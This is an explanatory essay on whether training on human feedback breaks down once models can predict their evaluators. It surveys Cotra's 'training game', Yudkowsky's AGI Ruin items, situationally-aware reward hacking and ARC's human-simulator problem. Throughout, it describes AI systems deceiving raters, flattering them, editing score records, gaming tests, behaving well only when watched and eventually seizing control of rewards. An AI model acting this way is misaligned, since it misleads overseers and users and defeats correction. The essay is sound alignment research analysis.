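# Threshold arguments that human feedback fails once models can predict their evaluators

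## Training a model on human ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare or score these outputs, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model so that its later outputs receive higher ratings. Developers use RLHF for tasks that are hard to write down as a formula, such as giving a helpful answer or a fair summary. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, and developers still use some form of it to train the leading language models.

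Raters make mistakes, and a model trained on their ratings learns from the mistaken ratings too. Some AI safety researchers argue that training on human ratings works despite these mistakes only while the model cannot predict its evaluators well. Once it can, they argue, training rewards satisfying the evaluator over doing the task, and the change may come suddenly, within a narrow range of capability. Whether they are right depends partly on details of the training process. An *evaluator* is whoever or whatever scores a model's output, either a human *rater* or a model acting as a *judge*. The *policy* is the model in training, seen as a rule for choosing outputs.

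### The steps of training

Developers begin building a language model with pretraining, in which they train a neural network on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, to predict each word or word fragment from the ones before it. The network learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason, but it does not learn to answer questions consistently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method (Lambert, 2025), compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B outputs George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which also went through later stages of training, outputs Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops.

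The first of those later stages is instruction tuning, in which the model imitates a collection of good answers. But good answers are expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or tact there is no single correct one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So the developers show raters a prompt with two answers and record which they prefer. In one comparison reproduced in the survey, two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the rater preferred that answer.

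Reinforcement learning needs far more ratings than people can supply, so the developers next train a *reward model*, a separate network that predicts raters' preferences and takes their place during training. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, estimated that this substitution cuts the amount of human interaction by a factor of roughly a thousand. The usual form of reward model gives every answer a single number, r, and turns the difference between two numbers into a probability:

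P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of winning the comparison, while an answer that scores two points higher should win about 88% of the time. Chess ratings work similarly. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The reward model therefore learns to predict what raters choose, but the procedure gives it no information about whether they chose well.

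In the last stage, the policy generates several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The cycle then repeats with new prompts. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for this sequence, used about 10,000 examples for instruction tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, according to Lambert.

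### The objective and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning on the reward model's score alone tends to go wrong. The policy can drift far from the model it started as and exploit weaknesses in the reward model, as Liu and colleagues explain. Developers therefore subtract a cost for drifting, and the policy π is trained to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the answers y that the policy gives to prompts x. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model π_ref, usually the instruction-tuned model from which this stage began. The divergence is the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), averaged over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The number β sets how heavily the objective penalizes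 this divergence. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the reference model, even where moving further away would earn a higher score.

The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one, so ideal training multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often and one of them scores a point higher. The higher-scoring answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other if β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely if β is 0.1.

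An answer that starts out a million times less likely than a common rival must score 13.8 points higher at β = 1, or 1.4 points higher at β = 0.1, to become equally likely. Practical algorithms only approximate this solution, but it shows that the KL penalty discourages strange outputs, which rules out many ways of exploiting a reward model. However, an extra point multiplies an answer's probability by the same amount whether it comes from a better answer or a scoring mistake.

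### True quality, the rating and the predicted rating

An answer's true quality is how well it does what the developers wanted. Its rating is what a person would give it, and its score is the reward model's prediction of that rating. Of the three, only the score is part of the training objective, and any two of them can differ.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give a precise account of how ratings part from true quality. They suppose that a person cares about certain features of a model's behaviour, each with some weight R. The true value of the behaviour is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The rating is the same sum with one substitution: in place of the features that are present stand the features that the person *believes* to be present. The error in the rating is therefore

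Σ (believed feature − actual feature) × R

On this account, a rater with perfectly sound values still gives a wrong rating if their belief is wrong. Lang and Forré list reasons why ratings fail to reflect true value. The rater may see only part of what happened, or may see everything but lack the competence to judge it, as with an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture. People may also be unable to express their values as an explicit number.

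An error in predicting the ratings is different from an error in the ratings themselves, and an experiment by Christiano and colleagues isolates the first kind fairly well. They trained policies to play the video game Pong using comparisons from a program that consulted the real game score, so the ratings contained no misjudgement. When they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. The reward model had captured only part of what the comparisons were meant to convey. They fixed this by continuing to collect comparisons as the policy changed, so that the reward model was also trained on the kind of play it had to score.

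Fresh comparisons of that sort do not correct a rater's false beliefs, and a better reward model reproduces the rater's mistakes more faithfully. The threshold argument is therefore mainly about the gap between true quality and the rating, and it would apply even if reward models were perfect. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the overall distance between the true objective and the reward used in training. Researchers measure this distance when they plot reward against true quality over the course of training. It combines misjudgement by raters with misprediction by the reward model, so researchers cannot tell from a large proxy gap alone which of them caused it.

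### Random and systematic error

How much rating mistakes harm training depends heavily on whether they follow a pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) showed this by training small language models on sums that could be checked exactly, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A checking program gave each answer a reward of 1 if it accepted the answer and 0 if it rejected it. With an accurate checker, the share of correct answers rose from about 20% to about 90%. The researchers then introduced faults into the checker.

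Suppose the checker accepts 20% of wrong answers at random. A wrong answer now earns 0.2 on average and a right one still earns 1, so getting the sum right remains the best policy, and the model can't influence which wrong answers are accepted. In general, if the checker accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, the average advantage of being right shrinks from 1 to 1 − a − b. Learning can continue as long as this is positive. Egashira and colleagues found that moderate random error slowed training but left the final result much the same. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, reach a similar conclusion, but add that random errors can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or a KL penalty applies. The formula above suggests why the penalty would have that effect, since halving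 every difference in reward is equivalent to doubling β.

Suppose instead that the checker accepts any answer containing a particular word. A wrong answer with the word then gets the same reward as a right one, and the model can always include the word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy stalled at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. The results differed because the model used the two words in different kinds of answers. It put "Certainly" at the start of ordinary worked solutions, which were mostly correct, but with "python" it wrote some code and then gave an arbitrary number as the code's output.

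A *systematic error* is a rating mistake that recurs in recognisable cases. An evaluator has a *blind spot* when the mistake is to score some kind of output reliably too high. The distinction between systematic and random error matters to the threshold argument because only systematic errors can be predicted. A model with perfect knowledge of a rater who erred purely at random could use that knowledge only to do the task. In the early method, Christiano and colleagues allowed only for random error, assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Egashira and colleagues planted their errors in a program, so their results show how the mechanism works but not how much human error is predictable.

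### The robot hand of 2017

The best-known early case of a policy exploiting a rater's systematic error comes from the same 2017 project, a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind. Raters watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the clip closer to the desired behaviour. The method taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), also describes a failure. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object (a ball in most retellings) learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

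The true quality was low and the rating was high. The reward model may have predicted the ratings with complete accuracy. Lang and Forré use the case to illustrate their proposal. Someone who knew that the raters believed the ball had been grasped could treat their approval as approval of grasping rather than hovering.

It is tempting to describe the robot as having worked out how to fool its viewers, but it had no means of doing so. The policy had read no text and knew nothing of people, cameras or depth perception. In this method, as OpenAI explains, the policy starts by acting randomly. Presumably some early movements happened to bring the hand into the line of sight, raters preferred those clips, and the algorithm made such movements more frequent. A blind spot, a policy that varied its behaviour and a reward for whatever looked right were enough. The episode therefore counts against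 any claim that evaluators are safe from exploitation until models understand them. What an ability to predict raters might add is a way to reach a blind spot without first stumbling on it. (How far trained language models now mislead their raters is a separate, empirical matter.)

### Judges and automatic tests

Human raters now supply only part of the reward. In 2024, Tülu 3 added a training stage in which a program checks the model's answers, mainly in mathematics. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, relied on such checks for a long run of reinforcement learning, then combined them with reward models for general preferences. Lambert describes 2026 recipes that train separate specialist models with extensive reinforcement learning, then merge their skills into one model. For work that no program can check, developers often use another language model, called a judge, to score the answer,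 sometimes against a written list of criteria.

The argument about raters applies to these evaluators with little change. The score from a judge or a test replaces the human rating, and where training uses that score directly, there is no separate reward model to mispredict it. The gap between the score and true quality remains. Wang and colleagues observe that a judge passes on its own biases and blind spots, and that a test of final answers ignores the reasoning that led to them. The findings that Gupta and Joshi collect include crude faults, such as judges that approve a response consisting of a single colon. They also cite a study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, in which an automated attacker found a repair known to be wrong that still passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. A program is also more consistent than a crowd of raters, which is usually an advantage,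 but a fixed test that errs once will err again in the same case, so a policy can learn its mistakes.

Models are meanwhile becoming better at predicting all of these evaluators. As they do, does training on the evaluators' scores degrade slowly or suddenly?

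## The argument that human feedback fails past a threshold

The case for a sudden failure took its present form in 2022, when several AI safety researchers described what they expected to happen if developers went on training ever more capable models on human ratings. These researchers disagree on important points, and none of them wrote a formal proof. Put together, their reasoning has five steps:

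1. Evaluators make systematic errors, so some kinds of output reliably receive higher ratings than they deserve.
2. A capable enough model can predict these errors.
3. Training favours whichever policy receives the higher ratings.
4. So, beyond some accuracy of prediction, a policy that aims at ratings earns more than a policy that does the task, and training favours it.
5. The change from one policy to the other is sudden, and it affects the model's behaviour in general.

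A *task-doing policy* does what the user asked, regardless of the rating. A *rater-satisfying policy* produces whatever it predicts the evaluator will rate highest, whether or not that does the task. The two often give the same answer because raters often prefer the best answer. They differ when the evaluator would overlook a flaw and rate a worse answer higher.

### What follows from the premises

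Systematic rating errors and a training process that favours high ratings are enough to produce some gaming, as with the robot hand of 2017, but only in blind spots that the policy finds by chance. A policy that can predict the raters doesn't have this limit. If it predicts them perfectly and chooses its answers accordingly, it gives the top-rated answer to every prompt, so no other policy can earn a higher average rating. A policy that does the task can match that average only if raters like its answer best on every training prompt, so a single blind spot leaves it with a lower average.

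Real predictions are imperfect, and failed deceit can lower a model's score. Suppose a model has failed to repair a program and can either admit this or claim success. A false claim scores one point more than the admission if the rater believes it, and four points less if the rater sees through it. The false claim therefore scores higher on average only if the rater believes it more than 80% of the time. Honesty scores higher until the model can predict the rater accurately enough to pick out occasions when belief is that likely. The statistician Jacob Steinhardt has tried to calculate a threshold of this sort.

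However, 80% is the break-even point for only one kind of case. A flattering remark brings almost no penalty when it fails, so even a model that predicts its raters poorly benefits from trying it. A fabricated experimental result might bring a large penalty, so a model would benefit only if it were nearly certain of going unnoticed. As prediction improves, gaming becomes worthwhile in one kind of case after another, and the total amount may rise quite smoothly.

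The first four steps therefore allow many small thresholds but do not imply a large one. A sudden and general change requires a further condition. Many kinds of case might reach their break-even points at about the same level of capability, or the model might learn a single procedure that replaces many separate habits at once, such as working out what this evaluator rewards and then producing it.

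### Why a good predictor of raters predicts their mistakes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the best-known statement of the first two premises in item 20 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of more than 40 reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best explanation of their ratings includes these errors, so a system that learns faithfully from their feedback will learn an inaccurate description of what people want.

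Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of summaries. In 950 pairs they choose the better summary, and in the other 50 they choose a longer one with an error they missed. The rule "raters choose the better summary" predicts 95% of the choices. The rule "raters choose the better summary, except when a longer one has errors that are hard to spot" predicts all of them. Any procedure that selects for accurate prediction will end up with the second rule, given enough data and enough capacity to represent it. If the 50 mistakes had been random, no rule could have predicted them.

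A compact pattern, meaning one that takes few words to describe, is easier to learn than 50 unrelated exceptions. Yudkowsky stresses that the problem lies in the environment and not in the learning system, so a better learner does not help because it just finds the exceptions sooner.

In item 20, Yudkowsky then moves quickly from prediction to disaster. His conclusion is about a system that *perfectly* learns and *perfectly* maximises the ratings, and it doesn't cover the lower accuracies that models reach first. How much a model stands to gain at those accuracies depends on how often raters err and by how much, which researchers can measure.

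Yudkowsky also does not think that training on ratings produces a system that pursues ratings. In item 16 he argues that training hard on an exact objective does not create a matching goal inside the system. Natural selection shaped humans entirely by reproductive success, yet people do not try to maximise their number of descendants. Item 20 is best read as an argument that ratings are the wrong target, and it leaves open what a model trained on them will become.

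Later in 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team gave their views on the list in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. In the recorded comments on item 20, members accept that raters err predictably but question the conclusion. One mostly agreed but called the item misleading, since a major hope is to make the oversight process smarter than the model, so that the model cannot easily exploit the remaining errors. Another agreed with the literal statement but was unsure whether developers could build in enough self-correction where it matters most. They seem right to question the conclusion rather than the claim about raters, because errors can be predictable in principle without a particular model being able to predict them, and premise 2 needs a model that understands the evaluators better than they understand it.

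### Cotra's training game

The fullest version of the argument is an essay by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), she imagines a company, Magma, that trains a single model, Alex, to do the desk work of a scientist. Alex receives images of a computer screen and outputs keystrokes. Magma trains Alex first to predict many kinds of data and then to imitate people's actions. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning on tasks that range from mathematics puzzles to business advice, with human judgement as an essential part of the reward. Cotra assumes that this training makes Alex capable of advancing science on its own, and that Magma takes only basic precautions. She thinks this exact scenario is very unlikely, but that a more realistic one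 would lead to the same conclusions if it kept those assumptions.

Much depends on how well Alex understands its position, which Cotra calls *situational awareness*. She describes a spectrum that starts with computer-controlled characters in video games, which show no sign of knowing about a world beyond the game. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could output facts about language models and OpenAI but could not use them consistently, for example to predict a description of its own architecture. Laboratory mice may grasp that humans control their surroundings, though not what an experiment is. Dogs can learn that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking, and schoolchildren draw subtler conclusions about their teachers. Cotra expects Alex to end up further along, like an English major who knows how a professor's politics affect essay grades.

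Cotra does not think this would take brilliant insight on Alex's part. The ratings carry information about what people notice and believe. Magma would want Alex to know that it is an AI model, since that makes it a better assistant, and to be good at machine learning research, which includes designing training processes like its own. In a talk, *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, she adds that a model that really understands its training process can make better predictions, so training pushes models towards that understanding.

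Models have become more situationally aware since GPT-3. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) reports that a version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about models' architecture and training, where earlier tests had been inconclusive. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) says that models appear to become more situationally aware as they become more capable, and that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations.

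But premise 2 requires only one part of situational awareness, the ability to predict how an evaluator will respond. A model could have this ability without having information about its own architecture, and vice versa. The more relevant evidence is about how well pretrained models can already predict their readers.

Given high situational awareness, Cotra argues, training would push Alex to *play the training game*. This means making its behaviour look as good as possible to Magma's researchers while knowingly disregarding their intent wherever that brings more reward. She describes several kinds of case in which it would:

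- The raters are wrong about a fact and Alex has better information. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, saying that the Earth goes round the Sun would have earned less than denying it. Cotra would be very surprised if Magma's engineers had no comparable errors of their own.
- Alex can improve the raters' impression of it. It could appear kinder or harder-working than it is, or lean towards their political views, much as a barista's charm brings in tips.
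- Alex can raise its measured performance by causing harms that people tend to underrate, such as rare disasters or small costs spread over many people. It might run Magma's supply chain more efficiently from day to day while leaving it exposed to an occasional severe shortage.

In the *Appendices* to the essay, published on the blog Cold Takes, Cotra adds a more blatant possibility, in which Alex edits the records that raters see or the software that stores their scores. She considers this more speculative, partly because Alex would be penalized heavily if caught.

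These cases require very different amounts of foresight. Flattery works on most people, as Cotra notes, so a model needs to know almost nothing about an individual rater to benefit from it, but hiding a flaw from a specialist requires a good idea of what that specialist will check. Her examples therefore fit gaming that spreads gradually at least as well as gaming that spreads suddenly.

Cotra concludes that straightforward honesty can at best tie with playing the training game. They would tie only if Alex could never realise during training that dishonesty would get more reward. If there were even a few situations where it could, Alex would do best to look out for them and behave well the rest of the time. Even if they tied, it would be unclear which strategy training would produce. She thinks more careful raters would not remove the incentive to play the training game, because Alex's best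 strategy would then be to manipulate them.

This argument repeats the comparison with a perfect predictor and depends on the same condition. A policy that looks for chances to deceive will sometimes misjudge them. Magma could make such mistakes more likely by planting false opportunities to cheat and penalising Alex for taking them. Cotra grants that these traps would deter some bad behaviour, but expects that Alex will eventually know things no human knows and so recognise opportunities that nobody could have planted. That is plausible for a system that can advance science unaided. Weaker models may lose more reward from their misjudgements than they gain from successful deception, in which case honesty would earn more reward.

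### Whether training finds the higher-rated policy

Training may never find a policy, even one that would earn more reward than its rivals. Cotra considers whether honesty might be simpler or more natural for a neural network to learn, and whether a model punished for clumsy tricks early on would stay averse to tricks later. She finds neither possibility persuasive. Simplicity might decide the outcome if the rewards were almost equal, but she expects the difference to be substantial. She also points out that people, such as undercover agents, lie when a great deal depends on it, even though lying is difficult.

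She argues that anyone who expects a powerful model not to play the training game is claiming to know a particular way in which the training algorithm falls short of the best result. She would change her mind if she saw many results of the following kind in different areas. Researchers would show that a model has some ability, such as recognising the colour red, and devise rewards that favour using it, such as a reward for approaching red objects. They would then correctly predict that the model will do something else in particular, such as approach purple objects.

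This puts most of the burden of proof on the optimists, perhaps too much. The claim that training will find the highest-rated policy is also a prediction, and the KL penalty is a known reason why standard training stops short of that policy. Curves of true quality against optimisation pressure indicate more directly how far real training runs go.

Cotra's claim is about behaviour, so it is compatible with Yudkowsky's item 16. She told a commenter that she was agnostic about whether Alex would value reward for its own sake. A model with quite different aims might play the training game to further them. But gaming requires a model to act on its predictions about its evaluators, and her argument relies on training to make it do so.

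### Gaming only where nobody will notice

Ngo, an OpenAI researcher at the time, and his co-authors aimed to connect such arguments with published results in machine learning. They use *reward hacking* to mean gaining a high reward by exploiting the ways the reward departs from what the designers wanted. In *situationally-aware reward hacking*, the policy behaves as intended most of the time and exploits those departures only where it predicts nobody will detect it.

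Their examples include giving answers that match the supervisor's stated views, whether or not they are true, and telling only lies that existing tools for inspecting a model's internals could not expose. Another is recognising whether an episode is real or simulated, and using that to judge which misbehaviour will be penalised. As a precursor, they cite an experiment in which digital organisms, which are small self-copying programs, evolved to stop an unwanted behaviour during evaluation and resume it afterwards. The organisms did not understand their evaluators, so selection can produce this pattern even in very simple programs.

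Ngo and colleagues expect early situationally aware reward hacking to be crude and easy to detect. In their account, supervisors who punish these crude exploits discourage them, but also give an advantage to any exploits they fail to catch. Later, supervisors would struggle to tell whether a model had become better behaved or had learned which misbehaviour goes unnoticed.

The number of detected cases is therefore a poor guide to how fast the underlying behaviour is changing. A real collapse might not show up in the count at all, while a steady move towards subtler gaming could look like steady improvement and then, if someone introduced a better test, like a sudden collapse.

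### More gaming, general gaming and sudden gaming

This argument can refer to several different predictions. One is that gaming increases as models become more capable. Another is that gaming becomes the general strategy, so that a policy chooses all its answers by their predicted ratings. The *threshold claim* is that policies switch from doing the task to satisfying the rater abruptly, over a narrow range of capability. Gaming could become general without an abrupt change, by spreading steadily from one kind of task to the next. It could also jump in a single area, for instance when models become able to fool a particular set of software tests, without affecting their behaviour elsewhere.

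*The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a MIRI report (Rogero, 2026), finds that more capable models hack rewards in more sophisticated ways, but that results are mixed on whether they do so more often. This is roughly the pattern Ngo and colleagues predicted, although the results would look the same if some models actually gamed rewards less often.

The evidence on generality is mixed. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports an experiment, partly motivated by Cotra's essay, in which researchers trained models in environments that rewarded hacking. The models seemed to learn to seek apparent success, but mostly on tasks similar to those in training. By contrast, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that discovered reward hacks on coding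 tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated ways. Generalising to unrelated misbehaviour is worrying, but it differs from consistently trying to please evaluators, and the misbehaviour might even earn low ratings.

Cotra is more cautious about how suddenly models would change than summaries of the argument tend to suggest. She expects models to respond to incentives more as people do once their awareness and planning resemble those of smart humans rather than small animals, and she compares this change to improvements in their reasoning ability. In the comments under her essay, she describes a continuous pressure, because a model could do a little better in practically every complex training episode by being slightly less than forthright. She expects models to develop situational awareness early and a fixed, simple objective later, if at all.

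She does write that Alex might adopt the policy of maximising reward "nearly immediately", since pretraining would already have taught it about reinforcement learning. That would be a rapid change at the start of one training run, but the threshold claim is about how behaviour changes with capability. In a series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, each could quickly settle into slightly more gaming.

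Cotra also denies that gaming in the laboratory has to be catastrophic. If Alex only told white lies and put extra effort into whatever raters can easily see, she writes, its behaviour would resemble what students, employees and politicians do all the time. She worries about what the strategy generalises to after deployment, when many copies of Alex are changing the world faster than people can follow. At some point, Alex would get more reward by seizing control of the rewards than by continuing to please the people who give them. In her story, Alex's power relative to humanity's triggers this sudden change, and Alex could have been an excellent predictor of its raters for a long time beforehand.

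Yudkowsky comes closer to the threshold claim in items 13 and 15 than in item 20. In item 13 he argues that many problems of superintelligent systems will not arise naturally at safe levels of capability, such as a system deliberately changing its behaviour to look aligned. In item 15 he expects rapid gains in capability to break many safety properties at about the same time. His evidence is human evolution, in which contraception and much other technology arrived in one burst, very quickly by the standards of natural selection.

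Yudkowsky calls this the one known case of an optimisation process producing general intelligence, and thinks critics dismiss it too easily. But it is a single case, and natural selection could not respond within a few generations, whereas developers can collect new ratings while a model is in training. Items 13 and 15 were among those that most divided the DeepMind team. One member who mostly agreed with item 15 added that fast gains need not be discontinuous.

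Ngo and colleagues describe situational awareness as a spectrum and don't predict a sudden switch. They mention that new properties might emerge with little warning, but only as a reason to study the problem early.

A comment by dsj beneath Cotra's essay supplies the missing step by explaining how gradual improvement could lead to abrupt change. In dsj's scenario, Alex's world knowledge, planning and persuasiveness all improve smoothly. Alex occasionally considers deceiving the raters but correctly rejects the idea, because it is not yet skilled enough and the consequences of failure would be too severe. Eventually it estimates that the risk is low enough, and it deceives them successfully. Its abilities have improved only slightly since it last rejected the idea, but its behaviour has changed completely, and the researchers have seen no failed attempts to warn them. As dsj acknowledges,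 the scenario assumes that Alex is already trying to obtain reward. A model that only repeated the kinds of behaviour that had earned reward in the past would not weigh the risks of deception in this way.

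## Predicting an evaluator and acting on the prediction

The second premise of the threshold argument is about what a model can predict, while the conclusion is about how it behaves. A model might predict its raters' mistakes very accurately without using the predictions to choose its answers, just as a novelist may understand how a swindler works without ever cheating anyone. Researchers disagree about how readily training would lead a model to act on such predictions. It is also hard to tell whether training has done so, because several different processes can produce much the same behavior.

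### Four things that are easy to confuse

A model *knows what a rater will say* about some kind of output if someone can extract accurate forecasts of the ratings from it, including for outputs that the rater misjudges. Misjudged outputs must be included because a model that is good at arithmetic can forecast most of a competent teacher's marks by working out the right answers, without any information about the teacher. Testers can tell whether the model has such information only from its forecasts for answers that the teacher marks wrongly.

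GPT-4 could explain how someone might bribe or threaten a grader, but this ability did not show that it considered graders when writing its own answers. The absence of bribes also does not show that a model ignores its raters. Raters know that a chatbot cannot pay them, so a model that predicted them well would not offer bribes.

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score through a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task. It is a *learned habit* if the behaviour responds to features of the task and does not involve predicting the grader's response. The robot hand of 2017 is a clear example. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), a theoretical paper, likewise uses "optimising" without implying intention, for any search process that raises a score, such as gradient descent, which adjusts a network in many small steps.

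Suppose a model writes a program that returns the expected outputs for the visible tests and solves nothing else. The tests are the grader, so the model is responding to the grader in some sense, but it may only have learned to copy expected values whenever it sees a test file. To find out, a researcher could tell the model that nobody will run those tests and that an expert will read the code instead. If the model believes this and copies the values anyway, the behaviour is probably a habit.

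A model is *reward-seeking* when it chooses its behaviour based on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. It might value high scores for their own sake or as a means to something else. *What goals will AIs have?* (2025), a list of hypotheses about future systems, distinguishes the goal of scoring highly from goals that only correlated with high scores in training. A model with one of these correlated goals might pursue it in a new setting even if doing so no longer earned reward.

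Ambiguous instructions make this definition harder to apply. Suppose a user asks for a short summary, and the model reasons that the grader probably expects fewer than 100 words. This counts as reward-seeking under the definition, but it is harmless because the grader's expectations are decent evidence of what the user wants. The same model would be a rater-satisfying policy only if it also followed the grader when it knew the grader was wrong.

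*Sycophancy* means shifting an answer towards what the listener wants to hear, further than any evidence from the listener would justify. A pharmacist's objection to a dose gives the model a reason to reconsider, but a poet's hope for praise is not evidence that the poem is good. Suppose a model praises a bad poem even though it knows that a strict examiner will penalise flattery. This is sycophancy without reward-seeking, presumably a habit left over from raters who liked compliments. A reward-seeking model would criticise the poem. If the examiner were vain, both models would praise it, and nobody could tell them apart by reading their answers.

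### Reasoning about the labeller or as the labeller

Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, drew a related distinction in a 2015 post, *Two Kinds of Generalization*. Suppose a system learns from pictures that people have labeled. It might learn to predict which label a person would choose, or it might learn to connect pictures with descriptions directly, much as the person's own brain does. Either system outputs "apple" when shown a photograph of an apple.

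The two systems can respond differently to a picture that contains only the words "I'll give you $100 if you classify this as an apple". The system that reasons *about* the labeller has to estimate whether a person would take the money, and may well output "apple". The system that reasons *as* the labeller just has to classify a picture of text with no apple in it. Both may have learned the training labels perfectly, since the training pictures contained no bribes.

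Such a picture would rarely turn up by chance, but it matters when something searches for whatever gets the highest apple score, because a powerful enough search would find bribes, threats and other ways to influence a labeller. RLHF runs such a search, with the reward model in place of the labelling system. A reward model that reasons about raters therefore exposes their blind spots to the policy, even if the policy has no information about people.

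The kind of system that emerges depends on what the learning procedure favours. Christiano suggested that a search for simple programs would tend to find systems that reason about the labeller, while a search for small circuits would tend to find systems that reason as the labeller does. A short program can run for an enormous time, so it could specify a person indirectly and then work out what that person would do. A small circuit has no room for that extra computation. Neural networks resemble circuits in that each step uses a fixed amount of computation, but the largest ones are big enough to contain a usable model of a labeller, so the distinction doesn't settle which kind of system today's training produces.

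### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turned the distinction into a precise problem. It describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond by operating a vault's machinery, using sequences of actions too complicated for people to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence, and people judge whether the forecast looks good. A sequence that stops a burglar looks good, but so does one that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake. To forecast the video correctly in the second case, the predictor must contain, in some form, the information that the real diamond is gone.

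An obvious remedy is to add a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on simple scenes where they are sure of the answer, hoping that it will also answer honestly about scenes they cannot judge. Two very different reporters would pass this training:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into human terms, and gives the answer that follows from it.
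- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that answer.

When a fake diamond would fool everyone, the translator outputs that the diamond is gone and the simulator outputs that it is safe. But training never includes a correct label for such a scene, and better labels can at most make the translator's score equal to the simulator's. Suppose people answer 10,000 training questions. If they get 20 wrong, a perfect simulator still matches all 10,000 answers, while a perfect translator matches only 9,980. If they make no mistakes, both reporters match all 10,000.

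One of the report's proposals is to let a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the true answers. This would catch a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates a more thorough observer who checks for every trick a human operator could have invented. Such a reporter could pass training and still fail when the AI used a trick that depended on physics no human understands.

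Developers could instead try to favour the translator by penalising complexity, since the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas the translator only has to map the predictor's concepts to human ones. With a large enough predictor, however, the translator may be the more complex of the two, because its mapping grows with the predictor while the simulator's size depends only on how complicated people are. For example, to report how many people are in a room, the translator needs a fairly short mapping if the predictor represents solid bodies, but progressively longer ones if it represents molecules, atoms or fields.

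A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness. It could favor the simulator, even though looking up an answer sounds faster than simulating a person's whole train of thought. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, the translator may have to consult a great many of them, while the simulator may need only modest computation if the training questions are not too hard for a person to reason through. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider this objection less decisive than the one about complexity, because the translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. They leave open whether a clever choice of training questions could make honest translation faster than simulation.

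The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also considers penalising reporters that wait for the finished video forecast, because the simulator, unlike the translator, needs the video. But sometimes what a person will believe is settled before the facts are. For example, once a burglar has tampered with the camera, it is certain that nobody will notice a theft, even though he may not yet have decided to steal the diamond. A reporter under pressure to answer early could then report that the diamond is safe. Proposals from outside ARC had similar problems. ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state, but points out that a simulator could use that state as a random number to pick among the possibilities a person would consider.

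ARC rejects a method as soon as it can describe a plausible case in which the method fails, however unlikely that case is. These counterexamples therefore show that good scores on questions people can answer do not guarantee an honest reporter. The report does not estimate how often training would produce a simulator.

The simulator still matters to the threshold argument because it acts on a prediction of its evaluator without pursuing approval. It computes its own answer by predicting a person's. Christiano, Cotra and Xu compare this to a short-sighted version of playing the training game that treats each question separately. A policy that satisfies raters could be equally unambitious.

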